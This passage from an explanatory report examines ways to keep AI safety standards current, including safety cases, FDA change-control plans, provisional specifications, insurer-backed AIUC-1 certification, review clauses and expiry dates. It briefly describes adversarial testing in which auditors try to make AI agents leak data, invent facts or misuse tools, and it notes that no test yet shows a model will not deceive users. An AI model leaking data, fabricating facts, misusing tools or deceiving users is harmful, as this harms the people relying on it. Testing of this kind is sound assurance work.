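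These problems need different remedies. Scientists do not yet agree on how to measure some risks, and more committee meetings will not settle that. Some company practices conflict with established risk management, which a committee could address by adapting the older standards or asking the companies to change. In other areas, people agree on what to do but companies do not do it, so a standard could help almost at once. Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems into these groups but deliberately recommend no solutions.

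*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed AI safety arrangements in 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August. At most seven countries, or fewer than 30 per cent, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The same was true of the ability to control how companies deploy AI and what permissions it gets. Most countries did better at setting up institutions than at technical testing or checking whether companies comply. The review counts arrangements on paper and doesn't measure how well they work. The lack of incident reporting is a particular problem for AI standards committees, which have few records comparable to the accident investigations that aviation and railway committees learn from.

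### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people can fix them

Better tests improve safety only if someone acts on the results. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws in software, and in 2026 software maintainers could not keep up. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws since the start of the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI (Clubic, 2026, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*).

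Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its models have found. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 per cent had a recorded repair. This probably understates the work done, since some reports were recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws before anyone updated the ledger, but delays in record-keeping are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

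A model can search thousands of programs at once. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else. The backlog changes each month by

change in backlog = flaws found − flaws fixed

If models find 500 flaws a month and maintainers fix 200, the backlog grows by 300 a month. If the models find twice as many and maintainers still fix 200, it grows by 800. AI can also write fixes, and large companies have used it to speed up their work. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). But someone must still approve each fix, and customers must install it.

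Most of the flaws will never cause harm. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of them, roughly the same share as before. But the total had more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws more than doubled too. Maintainers would gain most from knowing which flaws attackers are likely to use, so they could fix those first.

The flaws also show that AI helps little if it speeds up only one step. The Board of Trade took about ten years to recognize the problem with its lifeboat scale, whereas a model can now recognize a flaw in hours. Repair, certification and replacement still depend on how fast the people responsible for them work, and in the meantime attackers can use similar models to look for the same flaws.

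## Ways to keep safety rules current, and how they have fared

Regulators, standards bodies and insurers have tried several ways of keeping safety rules closer to the technology. Advance approval of changes to medical AI in the United States has the most data behind it. It can save a manufacturer about five months on an update, but no count has found it used for more than about one in six devices. Most of the other methods are too new to judge. Speed also has dangers. For example, the first standard for wireless encryption left homes and shops with a broken method for years.

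### Setting a goal and asking for a safety case

A regulator can write a rule that sets a goal and leaves the method to the developer. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. When the technology changes, the developer rewrites the argument, and no committee has to revise the rule. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

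A company that wants to run driverless taxis in one city might make the main claim that they injure pedestrians less often than careful human drivers do there. That claim depends on smaller ones, such as that a taxi can see pedestrians at night and stop safely after losing a sensor. The company gives evidence for each smaller claim and explains why the evidence supports it. The explanation matters because a thousand successful tests in dry weather are little evidence that a taxi can drive safely in snow. Feakins and colleagues criticise one framework for AI models because it attaches evidence directly to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks, without an argument connecting the two.

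UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles, works this way. A company that follows it must write a safety case covering the vehicle's whole life, work through long lists of possible hazards, have an independent assessor check the argument, and keep watching for signs that its assumptions were wrong. The standard does not specify which sensors to fit or how many miles to test. UL, which also publishes the table saw standard, released the first edition in April 2020 and new ones in March 2022 and March 2023, whereas the industrial robot standard went 14 years between editions. UL 4600's effect on crashes is unknown. It sets no minimum level of safety for vehicles, and the companies that choose to follow it may be more careful anyway.

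The main criticism of safety cases is that developers write them for their own systems. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what the developer had already decided. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An outside adviser had also supported the safety case without checking it properly, so hiring a reviewer does not guarantee that errors will be found.

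Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has drafted several safety case outlines for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work starts too late. The developer finishes a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but they base their argument for safety mainly on decisions made during design.

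This objection will become more important as models improve. Once tests can no longer rule out a danger, the developer must show that its safeguards work, which depends on how it trained the model and organised the work. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries instead that writing a safety case encourages poor reasoning, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence that engineers collect about risks throughout development.

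Safety cases also move work from the committee to the reviewer. Suppose five developers each release a major model every four months, and a thorough review takes one team two months. The regulator receives 15 safety cases a year and needs at least three teams of people who understand frontier AI, most of whom could earn more working for the developers.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews a medical device as it is on one date and expects it to stay much the same. Makers of AI devices want to retrain them as new data arrive. The FDA therefore lets a maker describe future changes in its application, in what it calls a predetermined change control plan. A plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025):

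- a list of the specific changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will learn of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together

FDA staff review the plan along with the device. If they and the maker cannot agree on the plan, the maker can withdraw it and may still get the device authorised. Once the plan is in force, the maker can retrain the device and release the new version without another application, as long as it passes the tests.

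The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. The plan allows the maker to speed up the software if its accuracy stays above a set level. The maker retrains it, finds that it works 20 per cent faster with equivalent accuracy, and records the change in its own files. To use the software with a different dose of the drug, the maker has to apply again, because the plan does not mention doses.

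A change made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use, maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness, and be specific enough to test. The FDA recommends that a plan list only a few changes, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new application. A competitor that seeks approval on the grounds that its product is similar to the device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later version updated under the plan.

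Fixed pass marks also prevent a device's performance from slowly declining. Suppose a device finds 95 per cent of tumours and each update only has to come within one percentage point of the previous version. After five updates, it might find only 90 per cent. A plan that requires every version to find at least 94 per cent rules this out. The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

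Device makers could save a lot of time if they didn't need a review for every update. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual kind of review took a median of 151 days in 2024. At that rate, a maker that updated its device once a year for five years would wait about two years in total if every update needed a review.

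Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), though researchers disagree about how few. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted plans over three years, and *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the results. The consultancy Innolitics counted them separately for 2025.

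| Count | Period | AI devices authorised | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |

Either these counts use different definitions or at least one is wrong, because the 2024 and 2025 figures add up to 58 plans, more than Dabek and colleagues found in all three years. By any of the counts, only a small share of devices have plans. Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure what the FDA expects. Some makers may also not need a plan, because they rarely change their software or make only small changes that need no review. The counts don't measure whether devices with plans are safer or improve faster.

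The shortcut itself took years to establish. The FDA proposed it in 2019, Congress authorised it in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024, which it updated in August 2025.

It also suits narrow devices much better than general ones. A maker can state in advance how many tumours its software must find, but would struggle to write a similar test for everything a chatbot might tell a patient. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, apparently none of which used generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The European AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defines in its first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, so a cautious provider may apply again anyway.

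### Provisional specifications and zero drafts

A standards body can publish a lesser document first and the full standard later. This has worked at least twice for machines that resemble today's AI systems. In 2016 ISO issued a technical specification with force and pressure limits for robots that work beside people. Robot makers could use those limits for nine years before the main robot standard included them. In January 2019 ISO published a provisional specification, written mainly for driver assistance, on cars whose sensors or software misjudge a situation even though nothing has broken. The full standard followed in June 2022 and also covered more automated cars.

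In the United States, NIST is trying to shorten the time before a standards committee has a draft to work from. Its staff collect comments from anyone interested, write a "zero draft" and offer it to a standards body, which develops it by the normal procedure. In 2025 NIST published outlines for two such drafts, one on testing AI systems and the other on documenting models and their data.

The pilot has produced little that a company can use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) mentions the pilot as a response to industry's demand for faster standards, but none of the four standards and frameworks the paper identifies as relevant to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) began as a zero draft. Even if ISO accepted a perfect draft, the votes, comment periods and publication would still usually take 40 weeks or more. The larger saving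 would come from avoiding a year or two of writing, which depends on whether committee members accept NIST's text or reopen its main choices.

### Standards backed by insurers

Insurers can also pay for standards. Property insurers founded UL in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. UL tested products and certified the safe ones, and its standards gradually became part of building codes. Trout and colleagues give the example of a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects sparking. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code required the device in 1999. American home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The new breakers probably account for only part of the decline, since wiring and appliances also changed and owners of old houses did not have to install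 the breakers.

The closest counterpart for AI is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents that a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025 and revises every quarter. At the current rate of progress, the length of task that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 each quarter, and would double more than 16 times between editions of a standard revised every five years.

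Frequent revision allows AIUC-1 to be specific. For false answers, it prescribes safeguards such as filters that check a response against its sources. ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention false answers and only requires organisations to define how they will check their systems. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that AIUC-1 is also more rigid and burdensome and keeps changing. Three of them, including the lead author, work for AIUC, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

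Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to carry out the audits, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the applicant's safeguards, helps close them, and then tries to make the agent leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. Schellman or another auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the audit takes place once a year.

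The same company therefore writes the standard, advises applicants, runs the tests, approves the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An AIUC-1 applicant likewise chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. The applicant also decides which of its agents to submit, so the certificate may cover a different agent from the one a buyer is considering, or the same agent with fewer tools.

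AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. They also expect safer agents to get better terms, as a car with airbags can cost less to insure (Fortune (2025)). This incentive is sound when the insurer bears the loss. If an audit cuts an agent's expected losses from $200,000 a year to $120,000, the insurer could lower the premium by up to $80,000, and a company would have reason to buy the audit if it cost less than the reduction. But the insurance creates no incentive to reduce harm that the policy excludes.

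Insurers now exclude many AI risks from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies, and regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the AI exclusions filed. Special AI policies pay at most about $50 million. Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is possible by 2030, but they advise insurers to exclude failures of the underlying models for now, because three providers supply over 80 per cent of the market and one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. This is prudent, but it means that insurers have little reason to press those three providers for safer models, and AIUC-1 has no requirements for them.

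The record so far consists mostly of announcements. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with an insurance policy based on the certificate, after a process with more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If an agent passed 5,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06 per cent, by the same reasoning as for failure-free hours. That is 600 failures in a million calls. The rate with real callers could be lower or higher, because they may be gentler or more inventive than the tests.

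More outsiders are becoming involved. Sensiba, another audit firm, has provisional approval to audit against the standard, and in October the American accountants' institute, which governs a widely used security report called SOC 2, joined AIUC to offer a certification (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Independent control over who may audit would answer part of Zeltser's criticism. Published figures on claims would be even more useful, because they would show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

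### Laws that schedule their own review

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier AI to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because these thresholds will become outdated, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027.

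The threshold could become outdated quickly. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a developer could use a ninth of the computing to match a model at the threshold. The law would not cover the new model, although it would be just as capable.

The department can only recommend changes, so an annual review may not produce an annual update. If the department reported each January, the legislature acted that autumn and the new definition took effect the following January, the definition would be 1.5 years old on average, by the formula for a rule's age. That would be very good by the standards of legislation, but it assumes that legislators agree every time. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the Act's computing threshold without a new law, which should be faster.

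Scheduled reviews have often run late elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency missed the eight-year deadline for reviewing its air pollution standards for many kinds of factory. Environmental groups sued, and in 2017 a federal court set new deadlines. A review clause therefore works better if somebody outside the agency can enforce it.

### Expiry dates and neutral decision-makers

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a scheduled review does, because the rule ends if they do nothing. The fees that pay for FDA device reviews expire every five years, and Congress has renewed them each time since 2002, often changing other device rules in the same law. Legislators had a good reason to act on time, since the FDA would otherwise have lost reviewers and manufacturers would have waited longer for decisions.

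The result is worse when the people who would suffer are less organised. In 2006 Congress created a three-year programme to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. It extended the programme repeatedly and then let it lapse in July 2023, so inspectors lost the power to enforce security standards at about 3,200 high-risk sites. An expiry date is therefore risky for a rule that protects the public, unless the old rule stays in force until a replacement is ready.

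A neutral decision-maker can shorten the bargaining inside a committee, and in Farrell and Simcoe's model even one who picks at random can help. Real decision-makers can often do better because they can judge the proposals. In January 1997 NIST announced a competition for a new American encryption standard. It received 15 eligible designs from around the world, invited everyone to attack them, and chose a Belgian design in October 2000. NIST published the resulting standard, AES, in November 2001, and it is still in general use. NIST had no product to sell, and cryptographers had an agreed way to compare designs. Much of AI safety lacks an agreed way to compare tests, so a neutral body would have to choose between them without knowing which one best predicts harm.

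### The case against speed

A standard that arrives too early can lock a poor method into millions of products. WEP, the first encryption method for Wi-Fi, was part of the wireless standard that the engineers' association IEEE published in 1997. It encrypted each packet of data by combining it with a stream of random-looking digits. The sender generated the stream from a secret key and a 24-bit number, and sent the number unencrypted with the packet. If two packets used the same key and number, they had the same stream. An eavesdropper could combine the two packets to cancel out the stream and, by guessing the contents of one, read the other.

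A 24-bit number has about 16.8 million possible values. An access point that sends 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits a second uses 917 values a second, so it has to start repeating them after about five hours. If it picks the numbers at random, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 4,800 packets, or about five seconds. A longer secret key did not help, because the open number stayed the same length.

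Researchers described these flaws in 2000 and 2001, and in August 2001 three cryptographers published a way to recover the key itself. By then WEP was built into equipment worldwide. In 2005 thieves broke into the network of the American retailer TJX through a shop's WEP-protected Wi-Fi, and by the company's count they took at least 45.7 million card numbers. The payment card industry did not ban WEP completely until June 2010.

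Haste only partly explains WEP's flaws, because the IEEE committee had been working since 1990. Cryptographers already knew that reusing a keystream was dangerous, but few of them took part in the design. WEP is therefore better evidence that wide participation helps than that long deadlines do.

NIST's search for quantum-resistant encryption is a stronger argument for patience. In July 2020, more than three years into the process, NIST named Rainbow as one of three finalists for digital signatures. In February 2022, a researcher broke one version of it in a weekend on a laptop. If NIST had moved faster, it might have made Rainbow a standard, and suppliers would have had to replace it in certified products.

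Speed can narrow participation further, because small firms, unions and consumer groups can rarely study a new draft every quarter. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that established companies can capture standards or tie them to their own tools, and that compliance costs then shut out smaller competitors and firms in poorer countries. Whoever writes the first draft also has an advantage, because later commenters mostly argue about details. Europe's accelerated procedure for its AI standards carries a similar risk.

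For AI, the most serious objection is that a standard may certify something nobody can yet measure. For example, no accepted test shows that a model will not deceive its users. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and harm to society. Such a certificate may be worse than none if it leads buyers to stop asking questions. It also gives its holders a reason to oppose a better test that they might fail.

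Supporters of early rules reply that a rule can be openly provisional. Wasi and colleagues want standards in numbered versions and separate modules, so that a committee can replace one part without reopening the rest. To repair WEP, for example, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, began certifying products in 2003 for WPA, an interim method based on a draft of the full replacement. Many existing devices could run WPA after a software update, so their owners did not have to wait for the finished standard in June 2004 and then buy new equipment.

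But calling a rule provisional does not make people stop using it. Researchers published an attack on WPA's interim encryption in 2008, but IEEE did not formally discourage using that encryption until 2012. The reply is convincing where owners can update their equipment cheaply and the interim rule has a date after which new products may not use it. It is weaker for hardware that lasts 15 years. Waiting is also risky because companies release AI models whether or not a standard exists, a point that opponents of early standards tend to leave out. For a danger that is already present, a rough rule that somebody must revise within a year or two is usually better than no rule, but a certificate should wait until somebody can measure what it certifies.

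| Design | Delay it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | Drafting and revision | Mixed: decades of use in other industries, but serious failures and little experience with frontier AI |
| Advance approval of changes | Certification | Moderate for time saved, weak for safety; few makers use it |
| Provisional specifications | Drafting | Moderate: usable rules years earlier for robots and cars |
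| Zero drafts | Drafting | Very weak: still a pilot |
| Insurer-backed standards | Recognition and revision | Good precedent in electrical safety; weak for AIUC-1, with no published claims data |
| Scheduled reviews | Recognition and legal reference | Mixed: agencies miss deadlines, and SB 53's first review is due in January 2027 |
| Expiry dates | Legal reference | Mixed: they force decisions, but protection can lapse |
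| Neutral decision-makers | Bargaining during drafting | Good for encryption, weak where nobody agrees how to compare proposals |
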